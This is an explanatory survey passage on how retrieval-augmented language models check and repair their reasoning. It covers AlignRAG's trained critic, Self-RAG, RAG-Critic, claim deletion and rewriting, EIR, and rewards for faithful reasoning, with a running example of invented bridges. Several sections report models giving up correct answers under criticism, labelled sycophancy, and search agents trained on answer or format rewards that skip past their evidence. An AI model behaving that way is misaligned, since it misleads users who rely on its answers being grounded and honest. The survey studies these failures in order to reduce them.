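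Without any passages, Qwen2.5 7B could produce the original value for 220 of the claims, but it followed the altered passages for 191 of those. So if a model already knows a fact, that is only weak evidence that it ignored its source. However, altering a passage shows only what the model does when the passage conflicts with its memory. In ordinary use the two usually agree, and both may contribute to the same sentence.

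## How does a trained critic correct reasoning, and how much does it help?

Wei and colleagues, who named reasoning misalignment, also proposed a method for correcting it, called AlignRAG. One model drafts a reasoning trace, a critic model compares the draft with the retrieved passages and writes a critique, and the first model revises its draft. They described the method in *AlignRAG* (2025), the final version of which is titled *Retrieval is Not Enough*. The method makes answers more accurate, though the size of the gain depends heavily on what it is compared with. It is much less certain whether the method also brings the reasoning closer to the evidence.

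### Why a model is a poor critic of its own reasoning

The simplest way to get a critique is to ask the model that wrote the draft. Self-Refine, a method from 2023, prompts the same model for an answer, then for feedback on that answer, and then for a revision based on that feedback. It requires no training. The Self-Refine paper reports gains on many writing tasks but only small ones on mathematics, where the model usually found nothing wrong with its own solutions.

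A model that reviews its own draft uses the same weights that produced the mistake. If it misread "opened to rail in 1931" as the date for road traffic, it is likely to misread the phrase again. If it ignored a passage because of something it learned in training, that training can also affect its feedback. The model can therefore rate its own output too favourably, a tendency called self-bias or self-preference.

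The draft may also make the problem worse by being in the input. In Jeripity Venkata's tests, most models became much less likely to accept a false document about a well-known fact once the conversation contained their own earlier answer. A model that has misread a passage may likewise keep its draft.

A separate critic avoids some of this, but it has parametric knowledge of its own. *Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory* (2025) describes critics that were given the correct answer in their prompt and still sometimes defended their own wrong understanding of the question. The critiques looked noticeably better when the critic had to restate the correct answer and judge the response against it before explaining anything, though this was an informal impression. A critic that can disregard a given answer can also disregard a passage, so using a second model is not enough.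 Wei and colleagues therefore trained theirs to base its critiques on the evidence.

### Making critiques from a contrast

Training a critic requires many examples of faulty reasoning, each with a good critique. Paying people to write them would be expensive, so Wei and colleagues generated them from 10,000 questions in five question-answering datasets.

They varied whether the passages that came with each question were relevant to it, helped to answer it, and were complete. The question of which of the two invented bridges carried road traffic first can again serve as an example.

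| Passages supplied | Relevant | Helpful | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recipe for salted cod | No | No | No |
| A note on the Corrow Bridge's architect | Yes | No | No |
| The Corrow Bridge's road date only | Yes | Yes | No |
| The road dates of both bridges | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the last row meets the conditions for misalignment, which require sufficient evidence. The training therefore covers the broader problem of reasoning from whatever the retriever returns. That is sensible for a working system, since Banerjee and colleagues found that a single search often misses some of the facts a question needs. But because the training is broader, a higher score afterward may not come from fewer misaligned traces.

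Llama 3.1 8B and a weaker model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, then answered each question from the same passages. The weaker model has about a sixteenth as many parameters. A language model compared the two answers and wrote a critique of the weaker model's answer. Wei and colleagues call this step contrastive critique synthesis.

Suppose both models receive the road dates of both bridges. The weaker model treats the passage on the Corrow Bridge as irrelevant and answers with the Arlen Bridge. The stronger model compares 1936 with 1934 and answers with the Corrow Bridge. Comparing the two responses shows where they diverge, so the critique can be specific: "The response sets aside the passage on the Corrow Bridge, but the question requires comparing both bridges. That passage gives 1934 as the year road traffic began, which is earlier than 1936."

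Without the stronger answer for comparison, a model asked to find fault might offer only general advice, such as reading the passages more carefully. Comparing the two answers also reduces self-bias, because the critique starts from a difference between two models rather than one model's opinion of its own work.

The method assumes that the stronger model's answer is better. This should usually be true when one model is so much larger, but a model with eight billion parameters still makes plenty of reading errors. If both models misread a passage in the same way, the contrast between their answers won't reveal the mistake. When the passages are incomplete, the stronger model may also do better because it learned more facts in training. A critique based on that contrast would teach the critic to favor a fact from training over an acknowledgment that the passages don't settle the question.

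### Training the critic

Critique fine-tuning then adjusts the critic's weights so that it becomes more likely to write the synthesized critiques. If *c*ᵢ is the critique for training example *i*, *x*ᵢ is the prompt that comes before it, and *N* is the number of examples, the training minimizes

*L*(θ) = −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(*c*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ; θ)

Here θ is the critic's weights. This loss is the usual one for training a language model on worked examples. The log-probability of a critique is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. A token to which the critic gave a 90% probability adds about 0.1 to the loss, while one to which it gave 10% adds 2.3. Training therefore changes the weights most in response to tokens the critic was unlikely to write.

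The loss rewards similarity to the synthesized critique, regardless of whether the critic's output is right about the passages or helps a model produce a better answer. A critique that gets only the year wrong differs from a correct one by just a token or two, so the loss is nearly the same for both.

Another difficulty is that the prompt *x*ᵢ includes the stronger model's answer as well as the weaker one in training, but only the weaker one in use. During training, the critic could learn to find the error by comparing the two answers and copying the year 1936 from the better one, without checking either passage. In use, it has to find 1936 in the passage on the Arlen Bridge. The gains in accuracy suggest that the critic learned something that works without the stronger answer. Training an otherwise identical critic without the stronger answer in its prompt would show whether this mismatch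 makes the critic less accurate.

The drafts also differ between training and use. The critic learned from the mistakes of a model with 0.5 billion parameters, but it later criticised drafts from models with 7 and 8 billion, whose mistakes are probably less crude.

### Critique and revision at test time

Once the critic is trained, nobody needs to retrain the model that writes the answers. Wei and colleagues describe AlignRAG as a "plug-and-play" module for existing RAG systems. If *M* is the writing model, *C* is the critic, *q* is the question and *D* is the set of retrieved passages, the procedure is:

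1. *M* writes a first draft, *y*⁽⁰⁾, from *q* and *D*.
2. *C* reads *q*, *D* and the current draft *y*⁽ᵗ⁾, and writes a critique, Δ⁽ᵗ⁾.
3. *M* writes a new draft, *y*⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = *M*(*y*⁽ᵗ⁾ ⊕ Δ⁽ᵗ⁾), where ⊕ means joining the two texts into one input.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 for a set number of rounds and returns the last draft.

Wei and colleagues call each round a critique-driven alignment step. One round takes three model runs (a draft, a critique and a revision), and two rounds take five.

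Take the bridge trace in which the model matched the question to the wrong date. The passages are the original ones, which give 1931 for rail and 1936 for road traffic on the Arlen Bridge, and 1934 for road traffic on the Corrow Bridge. The first draft reads:

> The Arlen Bridge opened in 1931. The Corrow Bridge opened in 1934. So the Arlen Bridge carried road traffic first.

A good critique would identify the faulty step, quote the evidence and explain what has to change:

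> The draft uses 1931 for the Arlen Bridge, but the passage gives that as the year it opened to rail. The question is about road traffic, which began there in 1936. The date for the Corrow Bridge is correct. The comparison should be between 1936 and 1934.

The model can now write:

> The Arlen Bridge opened to road traffic in 1936. The Corrow Bridge opened to road traffic in 1934. So the Corrow Bridge carried road traffic first.

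The critique is useful because it corrects how the model read the passage. A weaker critique, such as "The conclusion is wrong, the answer is the Corrow Bridge", would also lead to the right answer, but the model might keep 1931 in its trace and attach the new conclusion to it: "The Arlen Bridge opened in 1931. The Corrow Bridge opened in 1934. So the Corrow Bridge carried road traffic first." This reasoning would be worse than the draft's, which at least followed from its own premises.

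A critic can also damage a sound draft. If it misreads the passage, it may mark the correct date, 1936, as wrong and suggest 1931. The writing model then has to choose between the passage and the critique, and nothing in particular makes it favor the passage, especially since the critique is written as a correction.

For this reason, it matters when the revisions stop. Accuracy declines if AlignRAG runs for too many rounds, and the best number of rounds for a new question is not known in advance. *Retrieval is Not Enough* adds a variant, AlignRAG-auto, that stops automatically, so the operator doesn't have to choose the number of rounds. Ideally, it would leave sound first drafts alone and use extra rounds only on faulty ones.

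### How much accuracy improves

The main results are for a single revision. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the test datasets:

| Model that writes the answers | Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Plain RAG | 56.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Self-Refine | 58.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | AlignRAG | 62.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | InstructRAG | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AlignRAG | 60.6 |

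With Qwen2.5 7B, AlignRAG gained 5.2 points over plain RAG. Self-Refine gained 1.4 points, which is roughly the benefit of a second attempt with the model's own feedback. The other 3.8 points of AlignRAG's gain come from using the trained critic's feedback instead.

Some of those 3.8 points may come from facts that the critic contains and Qwen lacks, rather than from closer use of the passages. The critic was trained on contrasts that favoured Llama's answers. A simple control would be to have Qwen revise its answer using a draft from Llama instead of the critique. If accuracy rose by as much, the critique itself would be contributing little.

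AlignRAG compares much less favourably with InstructRAG. With Llama 3.1 8B, it led by 0.2 points, or two more correct answers per thousand, which is too small a difference to matter in practice. InstructRAG trains the writing model itself. A language model first receives a question, the retrieved passages and the correct answer, and explains how the passages lead to that answer. The writing model then learns to produce such explanations without being given the answer.

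At equal accuracy, InstructRAG takes less compute because it answers in one pass, while AlignRAG needs three. AlignRAG's advantage is that it leaves the writing model unchanged. An operator who cannot retrain a rented commercial model could still add a critic, and could keep the same critic when replacing the writing model.

### New datasets and a much larger critic

Wei and colleagues also tested the critic on out-of-domain questions, drawn from datasets it was not trained on, because it might only have learned what errors look like in its five training datasets. The abstract of *Retrieval is Not Enough* reports that the eight-billion-parameter critic improved performance over Self-Refine by 12.1% on these questions, but does not specify whether this is a relative gain or a difference in percentage points. If Self-Refine scored 50%, a relative gain of 12.1% would be about six percentage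 points.

According to the same abstract, the trained critic outperformed a standard critic with 72 billion parameters by 2.2%. This comparison tests the training better than the one with Self-Refine, because the larger critic is also separate from the writing model and presumably knows more than a critic a ninth of its size. If only independence and knowledge mattered, the larger critic should have won.

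However, the lead comes only from the two multi-hop datasets and SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. One would expect a trained critic to help most with multi-hop questions, because their traces contain more steps that can go wrong and the correction often depends on comparing two passages. For questions that need one fact, a large general model seems to be just as good a critic without special training.

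### Fixed answers and broken ones

A gain in average accuracy is a net figure. A critique can turn a wrong answer into a right one, but it can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. If *A* is the accuracy of the first drafts, *c* is the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and *b* is the share of right answers that it breaks, then

accuracy after revision = *A* + *c*(1 − *A*) − *bA*

With Qwen2.5 7B, plain RAG would answer 569 of 1,000 questions correctly and AlignRAG 621. The critic could have fixed 52 wrong answers and broken no right ones, fixed 80 and broken 28, or fixed 152 and broken 100. The average is the same in all three cases, but an operator could use the first critic without supervision, while the third would overturn about one in six of the answers that had been right.

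Revision helps only if *c*(1 − *A*) is greater than *bA*, which becomes harder as the writing model improves. Suppose a critic breaks 5% of right answers. The table shows the share of wrong answers it must fix just to leave accuracy unchanged:

| Accuracy of first drafts | Share of wrong answers the critic must fix to break even |
|---|---|
| 56.9% | 6.6% |
| 80% | 20% |
| 90% | 45% |
| 95% | 95% |

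The AlignRAG results come from small models that were wrong on about 40% of the questions, which leaves a critic plenty to fix. The same eight-billion-parameter critic could make the drafts of a leading model from late 2026 worse, because that model would make fewer mistakes and the remaining ones would probably be harder for the critic to recognise.

The formula also helps explain why too many rounds reduce accuracy. If *b* and *c* stayed the same in every round, accuracy would keep rising towards *c* ÷ (*b* + *c*), so a rise followed by a fall means that at least one of the rates changes. This is probably because the first round fixes the easy mistakes. Suppose it fixes 80 answers and breaks 28, which raises the number of right answers from 569 to 621. If the second round again breaks 5% of the right answers, it loses 31. If only 20 of the remaining wrong answers are fixable, accuracy falls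 from 62.1% to 61.0%. (Apart from the 569 and the 621, the numbers in this example are invented.) A critic that has learned to always find fault would have this effect, because each new round exposes every sound answer to another objection.

Other researchers have since made the two kinds of change part of the training. *ReCrit* (2026) compares a model's initial answer with its answer after a critical second look, and sorts the outcome into four groups:

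| First answer | Answer after criticism | Name in *ReCrit* | Treatment in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Correction | Rewarded |
| Right | Wrong | Sycophancy | Penalised |
| Right | Right | Robustness | Preserved |
| Wrong | Wrong | Boundary | Kept from dominating the training signal |

A reward based only on the final answer would treat the first and third rows alike, although correction requires the model to change its answer and robustness requires it to keep it. *ReCrit*'s reward improved accuracy after criticism on three sets of scientific questions, for models with four and nine billion parameters. After removing parts of the method one at a time, the researchers attributed the gains to scoring these changes and weighting the four groups, not to the reward for the final answer alone. The questions had fixed answers and did not involve retrieved passages, so the result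 may not carry over to RAG. But the approach addresses a gap in AlignRAG's training loss, which does not measure whether a critique helped or did harm.

How a critic words its objection also seems to matter. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) measured how often models abandoned right answers after two kinds of correction. One addressed only the outcome, and the other criticised the structure of the reasoning without asserting that the answer was wrong. Criticism of the reasoning rarely overturned right answers, which the paper explains by saying that a model with sound reasoning can check the objection against that reasoning. When the correction addressed only the outcome, more capable models were more likely to give up right answers.

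This favours critiques like the one about the 1931 rail date over a bare statement that the answer is wrong. But the evidence is thin, because the test used only 20 correct answers per model and did not involve RAG. With so few answers, a method that overturned none of them could still have a true rate of overturning correct answers above 10%.

### Better answers or better reasoning?

*Retrieval is Not Enough* concludes in its abstract that its approach "significantly improves reasoning fidelity". But the scores supporting that conclusion measure only whether the final answer is right, so the revision that kept the rail date and changed only the conclusion to the Corrow Bridge would count as a full success.

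Accuracy can also stay the same when reasoning improves. If a trace reaches the right bridge without giving the Arlen Bridge's road date, and the model adds the date after a critic flags the omission, the reasoning becomes sound but the score doesn't change. The results could therefore understate the effect on reasoning as easily as overstate it. A direct test would have a detector or human annotators check each step against the passages, before and after revision, and count the unsupported steps.

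AlignRAG also raised accuracy when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer. A conference slide for *Retrieval is Not Enough* presents this kind of robustness under the heading "When Retrieval Falters, AlignRAG Thrives". The higher accuracy helps a user who only wants the right answer, but it is evidence against better alignment with the passages. A model can sometimes infer a missing answer from related facts, but often it must use parametric knowledge, either its own or the critic's. Correctly supplying a missing date from memory, for example, improves accuracy without making the response more faithful to the passages.

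These gains should therefore not count as repairs of misalignment. Reporting the gain separately for questions whose passages contain every necessary fact would better measure what the method is meant to fix. Even then, a critic might supply the right answer from memory. To test for this, one could change a date in the passages, rerun the whole loop, and check whether the critique and the revision follow the changed text.

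Such a test matters more for a critic than for an ordinary RAG model because the critic's mistakes can look like evidence. If the critic wrongly writes that "the passage gives 1934", the writing model may accept the claim without checking it.

### Later critics

No independent team seems to have published a replication of AlignRAG, so the figures above rest on Wei and colleagues' own experiments. Later researchers have mostly changed the design. The critic in *From Extraction to Deduction* masks details it classifies as misleading before the reasoning starts, while AlignRAG's critic leaves the passages unchanged and comments on the draft. A system could use both methods, masking to handle false passages and comments to correct misreadings. But if a critic wrongly masks a true date, the reasoner can't use it, whereas a model that receives a bad critique can in principle still go back to the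 passage.

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *Critique-RL* that most methods for training critics rely on a stronger model to write the example critiques. To avoid this, they train a critic with two stages of reinforcement learning. AlignRAG needs only a modest supervisor, Llama 3.1 8B, which just has to be better than a model with half a billion parameters. That makes the training data cheap to produce, but it may also limit what the critic can learn. An operator who already uses the strongest available model to write answers has no stronger one to supply the better half of the contrast, and would have to train the critic on rewards or accept one weaker than the model it corrects.

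## What other ways are there to check and repair an answer before it is given?

In AlignRAG, a separate critic comments on a whole draft and the writing model revises it. Other systems have the writing model check itself, or check each claim instead of the whole draft. When they find a fault, different systems may pick another sentence, retrieve again, delete or rewrite the faulty claim, decline to answer, or discard the reasoning and answer again from the evidence.

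### A model that grades its own sentences

Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-RAG*, trained a single model to write an answer and grade it along the way. Its vocabulary includes extra tokens, called reflection tokens, that work as labels. They record four judgements:

- whether to retrieve passages before writing the next sentence
- whether a passage is relevant to the question
- whether the passage supports the sentence fully, partly or not at all
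- how useful the response is, from 1 to 5

When the model decides to retrieve, it writes one candidate for the next sentence from each passage and labels it. The program ranks the candidates by

score = *p*(sentence) + *w*₁ × relevance + *w*₂ × support + *w*₃ × usefulness

The support term is the probability the model gives to the label "fully supported", divided by the total probability of the three support labels. The other two terms work the same way. The default weights are 1, 1 and 0.5. An operator can raise the weight on support or have the program discard every candidate that the model labels as unsupported.

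GPT-4 labelled thousands of examples, and a smaller critic model learned to imitate it. The critic then inserted labels into 150,000 training answers. The final model writes the labels itself, so no separate critic runs when a user asks a question. This reduces the number of model calls but risks the self-bias that AlignRAG's separate critic is meant to reduce. The support label, like MiniCheck, also covers only one passage at a time, so a correct conclusion that combines two passages should never count as fully supported.

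On a set of questions with long answers, 66.9% of the seven-billion-parameter model's citations were correct, compared with 5.0% for a model trained on the same answers without labels or passages. Raising the weight on support improved the citations further but made the text less fluent. Asai and colleagues explain that longer, more fluent answers often contain more claims that are not fully supported.

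### A correction for each type of error

Some faults require new evidence. Corrective RAG, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, grades the retrieved passages before the model writes an answer. If it finds no correct passage, it searches the web; otherwise, it removes irrelevant sentences from the correct passages. This helps when retrieval fails, but not when a model misreads a good passage.

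Dong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *RAG-Critic*, try to cover both problems. They collected wrong answers from 15 open models on nine datasets and had a larger model describe each error in its own words. This produced about 4,000 usable labels, which they grouped into 19 types and then into seven broader ones. They trained a three-billion-parameter critic model to judge whether an answer is wrong and to label the error at all three levels.

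If the critic accepts the draft, the system returns it. Otherwise, a planning model writes a short program that can retrieve passages, rewrite or split the query, edit the passages and generate a new answer. It consults a table of suggested corrections:

| Error type | Suggested corrections |
|---|---|
| Incomplete information | Rewrite the query and retrieve more; refine the passages |
| Irrelevant information | Retrieve replacements; correct the passages |
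| Erroneous information | Correct the passages; correct the reasoning |
| Incomplete response | Retrieve more with the same query; add examples to the passages |
| Inaccurate response | Refine the reasoning; explain the passages |
| Off-topic response | Rewrite the query and retrieve replacements; split the query |
| Overly verbose response | Refine the passages; set aside the original reasoning |

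Correcting the passages carries the same risk as masking them in Critic-Reasoner, because the new answer can be faithful to the edited text but not to the source.

One example shows the repair of a retrieval failure rather than misaligned reasoning. The question was who had trained the most winners of the Melbourne Cup, a horse race, and the critic flagged that the passages did not give each trainer's number of wins. The program clarified the query, retrieved five passages and summarized each one, and the model then correctly answered Bart Cummings.

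A second example is less convincing. The question is about the director of the film *Eden and After*, but the retriever returned passages about other films and people. The model replied that it had no information, which was faithful to its evidence. The critic marked this as an error, which is reasonable for a system that can search again, but one of its labels was "External Knowledge Misuse". The paper lists the corrected answer as "Bart Cummings", apparently copied from the first example, so it does not show whether the repair worked.

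With Llama 3.1 8B, the full workflow raised the average score over seven datasets from 28.7 with plain RAG to 34.0. On HotpotQA, the F1 score for word overlap rose from 35.2 to 51.2, while Self-RAG scored only 17.6. Each test had just 100 questions. Without its critic, the workflow still scored 47.0 on HotpotQA, so the other steps produced about three-quarters of the gain there. On two sets of simpler questions, removing the critic eliminated most or all of the gain. A second round of correction added little.

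*Doctor-RAG* (2026) also diagnoses the type of failure, but then finds the earliest faulty step and repairs the trace from there. This avoids repeating the sound steps before it.

### Delete, replace or rewrite

Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested what happens when a system has more ways to repair a claim. A detector flagged 916 of 2,700 RAGTruth responses, and a program split these into 7,926 claims. A verifier, Qwen2.5 32B, estimated the probability that the source supports each claim. The 3,014 claims below 0.5 went to repair under three policies:

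1. Delete the claim.
2. Replace it with the most similar piece of source text, or delete it if that fails.
3. Have a smaller model rewrite it, and fall back on the second policy if that fails.

Before accepting new text, the program checked it for names, dates and numbers missing from the source, and the verifier scored it again.

In one case, an answer claimed, "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison." The source supported the possible prison term but not the arrest date. Deleting the claim removed both, while rewriting it kept the supported part, "She could face 15 years in prison." Replacement can go badly wrong, as when it swapped a claim about a restaurant's ambiance for a complaint about its menu.

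Three LLM judges then looked for unsupported content in the full answers. All figures are percentages:

| Measure | Untouched | Delete | Replace | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims kept | 100 | 62.0 | 71.6 | 79.3 |
| Text kept | 100 | 64.3 | about 75 | 80.1 |
| Answers judged faulty by Qwen2.5 32B | 93.6 | 54.4 | 61.9 | 65.2 |
| Answers judged faulty by Llama 3.1 70B | 91.4 | 65.3 | 69.1 | 70.5 |
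| Answers judged faulty by Gemma 2 27B | 99.2 | 95.0 | 96.4 | 97.7 |

All three judges ranked the policies in the same order, but their fault rates are not reliable, because they found faults in 74% to 98% of the untouched answers that RAGTruth's annotators had marked as clean. Qwen, which recorded the largest improvement, is the same model as the verifier and may share its mistakes. Deletion also has a built-in advantage, because one fault makes an answer count as faulty and a shorter answer has fewer places for a judge to find one.

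The verifier caught 85.8% of the claims that annotators had marked as unsupported, but annotators had marked only 40.1% of the claims it flagged. As a result, the system edited 83.5% of the clean answers, and deletion removed a quarter of their text. Some of these edits may have been right, since Yu and colleagues found that RAGTruth's annotators missed many faults.

Deleting claims can improve an answer's support score while removing good material, as the verifier's results show. Mulakkayala and colleagues could match 6,921 claims to human annotations, and the annotators had accepted 5,715 of them, or 82.6%. Deleting every claim the verifier flagged would leave 4,337, of which 96.1% are acceptable, but it would also remove 1,549 acceptable claims, more than a quarter of all the acceptable ones. An answer reduced to a single acceptable claim would score 100%. The study did not measure whether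 the repaired answers were complete or useful, so it cannot show whether readers would prefer the flagged claims deleted or kept.

Deletion is even less suitable for reasoning traces, because later steps depend on earlier ones. If a model correctly dates both bridges but names the wrong one as first, deleting the conclusion leaves two accurate dates and no answer. If the checker wrongly deletes the Arlen Bridge's road date, the right conclusion no longer follows from the remaining steps. When so little would be left, it is better for the system to say that it cannot answer, but none of these three policies includes that option.

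### Discarding the reasoning and keeping the evidence

*Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (Diehl and Lim, 2026) describes EIR, a method that searches for evidence in one run and then answers in a separate call that contains none of the reasoning from the search. EIR doesn't try to find the faulty step.

The model starts with the question and the titles of the available paragraphs. It can read up to six paragraphs, one at a time. After each, it updates a list of information it still needs and a list of conclusions, with the sentences that support each one. These lists guide what it reads next. The program separately stores an exact copy of every sentence the model reads, and the model cannot alter that copy.

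The search ends when the model submits an answer or runs out of turns. The program then discards both lists and the submitted answer, and gives the same model only the question and the stored sentences. A mistaken conclusion can still lead the search to the wrong paragraph, but it can't enter the final prompt. Removing the earlier answer should also make the model more likely to accept the evidence, as it did in Jeripity Venkata's tests.

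One question asks for the aunt of Humphrey, 2nd Earl of Buckingham. The paragraphs identify Eleanor de Bohun as his mother and Mary de Bohun as her sister. In a demonstration run, the model read both facts but reached a wrong answer during the search. The final call returned the correct answer, Mary de Bohun.

Diehl and Lim compared EIR with two methods that try to correct the reasoning. Reflexion repeats the whole search up to five times, with written feedback on earlier failures. In this test, an outside program that knew the right answer stopped it at the first exact match, which no working system could do. Agentic SSR checks every action before taking it. The table averages results for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 Mini on three multi-hop datasets, with 1,000 questions from each:

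| Method | F1 | Model calls per question | Cost per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search and answer in one run | 47.9 | 3.24 | $3.11 |
| EIR | 66.9 | 4.85 | $7.38 |
| Reflexion | 58.6 | 12.41 | $11.49–$12.74 |
| Agentic SSR | 47.5 | 35.29 | $26.81 |
| All paragraphs in one call | 65.6 | 1 | $1.67 |

EIR cost less than both correction methods and outperformed them, except against Reflexion on the MuSiQue dataset with Haiku. There, the two methods' F1 scores were not clearly different, and Reflexion's exact-match score was 3.9 points higher.

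The last row weakens the case for EIR's search on small collections, because giving the model all 10 or 20 paragraphs at once was nearly as accurate and cost less than a quarter as much. The result still supports answering in a fresh call, since this condition used the same final prompt and also contained no earlier reasoning. A model can't read every paragraph in a large collection, so Diehl and Lim also had the models search 5.23 million Wikipedia paragraphs. In that test, EIR scored 61.7 with GPT-4.1 Mini, and Reflexion scored 57.0. With Haiku, EIR scored 61.4 and Reflexion 62.2, a difference that could be chance, but EIR made 63% fewer calls.

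In the Wikipedia test with GPT-4.1 Mini, the final call turned 254 of the answers submitted during the search into exact matches and lost 33 that already matched. With Haiku, it gained 55 exact matches and lost 20. Some of these changes may be only in wording.

In the main test, 2,758 of EIR's 6,000 answers were not exact matches. For 1,248 of them, the model had never read at least one necessary paragraph, and the final call could not retrieve it. When Diehl and Lim supplied the missing paragraphs, only 27% of these answers became exact matches. For the other 1,510, a quarter of all answers, the model had read every necessary paragraph. Exact matching rejects some correct answers, so 1,510 is an upper limit on the number of errors made with complete evidence. Still, the result suggests that a clean prompt does not prevent misreading, and EIR does not check what the final call writes.

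### Extra calls and damaged answers

The methods differ widely in how much work they add:

| Method | Who checks | What it checks | After a fault | Extra model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RAG | The writing model | Each passage and sentence | Picks another candidate | None, but it writes a candidate per passage |
| AlignRAG | A trained critic | The whole draft | Rewrites the draft | Two per round |
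| RAG-Critic | A trained critic | The whole answer | Retrieves again, edits passages or rewrites | One if it accepts the draft; about nine in the Melbourne Cup example |
| Mulakkayala and colleagues | A separate verifier | Each claim | Deletes, replaces or rewrites the claim | About nine checks per flagged answer, plus any rewrites and rechecks |
| EIR | Nobody | Nothing | Always answers afresh | One |

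The figure of nine calls for RAG-Critic assumes one call for each query rewrite, summary and new answer. Dong and colleagues list only one call each for the critic, planner and generator. The number of calls is also only a rough guide to cost. Agentic SSR made seven times as many calls as EIR but cost less than four times as much.

More checking can also make answers worse. In *CRITIC-R1*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that an untrained critic lowered a search agent's F1 on HotpotQA from 44.5 to 41.4. They then trained the critic with a penalty of 1.0 for rejecting a correct answer and 0.3 for accepting a wrong one. F1 rose to 46.3, and the rate of harmful edits fell from 23.1% to 1.8%. Over five datasets, false alarms fell from 12.9% to 4.6%, but so did the share of wrong answers the critic caught, from 33.1% to 17.7%. Much of the added safety therefore came from intervening less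 often. Xiao and colleagues also tested AlignRAG for comparison, and it was less accurate than the agent with no critic on all five datasets. On three of them, its word-overlap scores were much closer to the agent's, so the grading method may explain part of the gap.

The harm from a checker's mistakes is easiest to see when people inspect every correction. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, had GPT-5.4 answer 160 questions from memory. GPT-4.1 mini then checked each claim against retrieved guidelines, and the system rewrote the claims it rejected. They ran this three times with each of four retrieval setups. Of the 606 claims rejected in the first round, 284 were real hallucinations, and the checker was wrong to reject 235. The rest conflicted with another source or a different version of the guidelines.

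The system still did much more good than harm, reducing genuine errors in the final answers to 1.7%, but its corrections introduced 17 of the 49 genuine errors that remained. These rates may not apply to ordinary RAG, where the model has the passages from the start and should make fewer errors.

One safeguard would be to change a claim only if two different verifiers reject it. When Masimov and colleagues had a second model judge 906 of the verifier's decisions, the two agreed on 74.2%. Requiring both to reject a claim would therefore prevent some bad corrections but leave more real errors in place.

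## Can rewards train a model to reason from its evidence?

Critics and verifiers usually correct a model's text after it is written, so the model can repeat the same mistake on the next question. Reinforcement learning aims to make the model less prone to the mistake. The model answers thousands of questions, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. What the model learns depends on what the score measures. An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, while a faithfulness reward depends on whether the evidence supports the reasoning.

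### Rewarding only the answer

*Search-R1* (2025) introduced the search agent whose citations Khan and Bhuyan tested. The Search-R1 agent writes a thought and a query, reads the passages that the search engine returns, and repeats this until it gives an answer. It receives a reward of 1 if the answer exactly matches the reference and 0 if not. *ReSearch* (2025) uses a similar design, but rewards word overlap with the reference answer and adds a reward for labelling the parts of the output correctly. Neither method needs examples of good reasoning, so the training data can be just questions and answers.

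Search-R1 leaves the retrieved passages out of the training loss, so the model learns only from the words it wrote. This made training more stable and improved accuracy, but it does not affect whether the model's reasoning agrees with the passages.

Suppose the model makes four attempts at the question about the two invented bridges. One attempt compares 1936 with 1934 and answers with the Corrow Bridge. Another gives the same answer but claims that the Arlen Bridge never carried cars. The other two answer with the Arlen Bridge. GRPO, one of the two training algorithms that Search-R1 can use, compares each reward with the rest of its group:

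adjusted reward = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, and the adjusted rewards are 1, 1, −1 and −1. Training therefore reinforces the false claim about the Arlen Bridge as much as the sound comparison.

An outcome reward can still improve reasoning indirectly, because a model that reads its passages correctly will usually answer more questions correctly. This effect is weak when the model can answer from memory or has a good chance of guessing right.

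### Three links in a search agent's trace

Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, measured how well such agents reason. The researchers, most of them at Amazon Web Services, split each trace into three links:

- Thought to search: does the query follow from the thought before it?
- Information to thought: does the next thought make proper use of the passages that came back?
- Thought to answer: does the last thought support the final answer?

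The link from information to thought is the closest to reasoning misalignment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged this link and the one from thought to search. For the link from thought to answer, a program checked whether the answer appeared in the last thought. These are the scores on HotpotQA, where 1 is the maximum:

| Agent | Exact match | Thought to search | Information to thought | Thought to answer |
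|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 0.433 | 0.817 | 0.564 | 0.774 |
| Search-R1 with a format reward | 0.436 | 0.827 | 0.236 | 0.122 |
| ReSearch | 0.406 | 0.808 | 0.586 | 0.912 |
| DeSA 7B | 0.424 | 0.256 | 0.160 | 0.485 |

All four agents were about equally accurate, but their scores for using the retrieved information ranged from 0.160 to 0.586. An agent's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how it uses its evidence.

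When Search-R1 also received a reward for correct formatting, its information-to-thought score fell by more than half, though exact match barely changed. Zhou and colleagues read the traces and found that the agent often issued another query without discussing the passages it had just retrieved. It also tended to keep searching until it reached the limit and had to answer. ReSearch also has a format reward but doesn't show this effect, so the details of the reward or the training must matter.

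In one of Search-R1's traces, the question was "What was Louisa Goldman's husbands title?" The search returned a passage on the banker Walter Sachs, which named his parents as Samuel Sachs and Louisa Goldman. The agent wrote that there was no information about Goldman's husband, repeated the search, and answered "partner", Walter's position at Goldman Sachs.

The score of 0.564 doesn't mean that 43.6% of Search-R1's reasoning was misaligned. The judge's prompt asked only whether the reasoning "considers the retrieved information", which is much looser than asking whether the passages support it. A judge that followed this wording literally could accept the thought about Louisa Goldman because it discusses the search results. The score also covers searches that failed to return enough evidence. It shows that outcome rewards left room for improvement, but without a score for the same model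 before training, we can't tell whether they made the reasoning worse.

### A small reward for faithfulness

Zhou and colleagues then added faithfulness to Search-R1's reward, in a method called VERITAS:

*R* = 1.0 × exact match + 0.05 × information to thought + 0.02 × thought to answer

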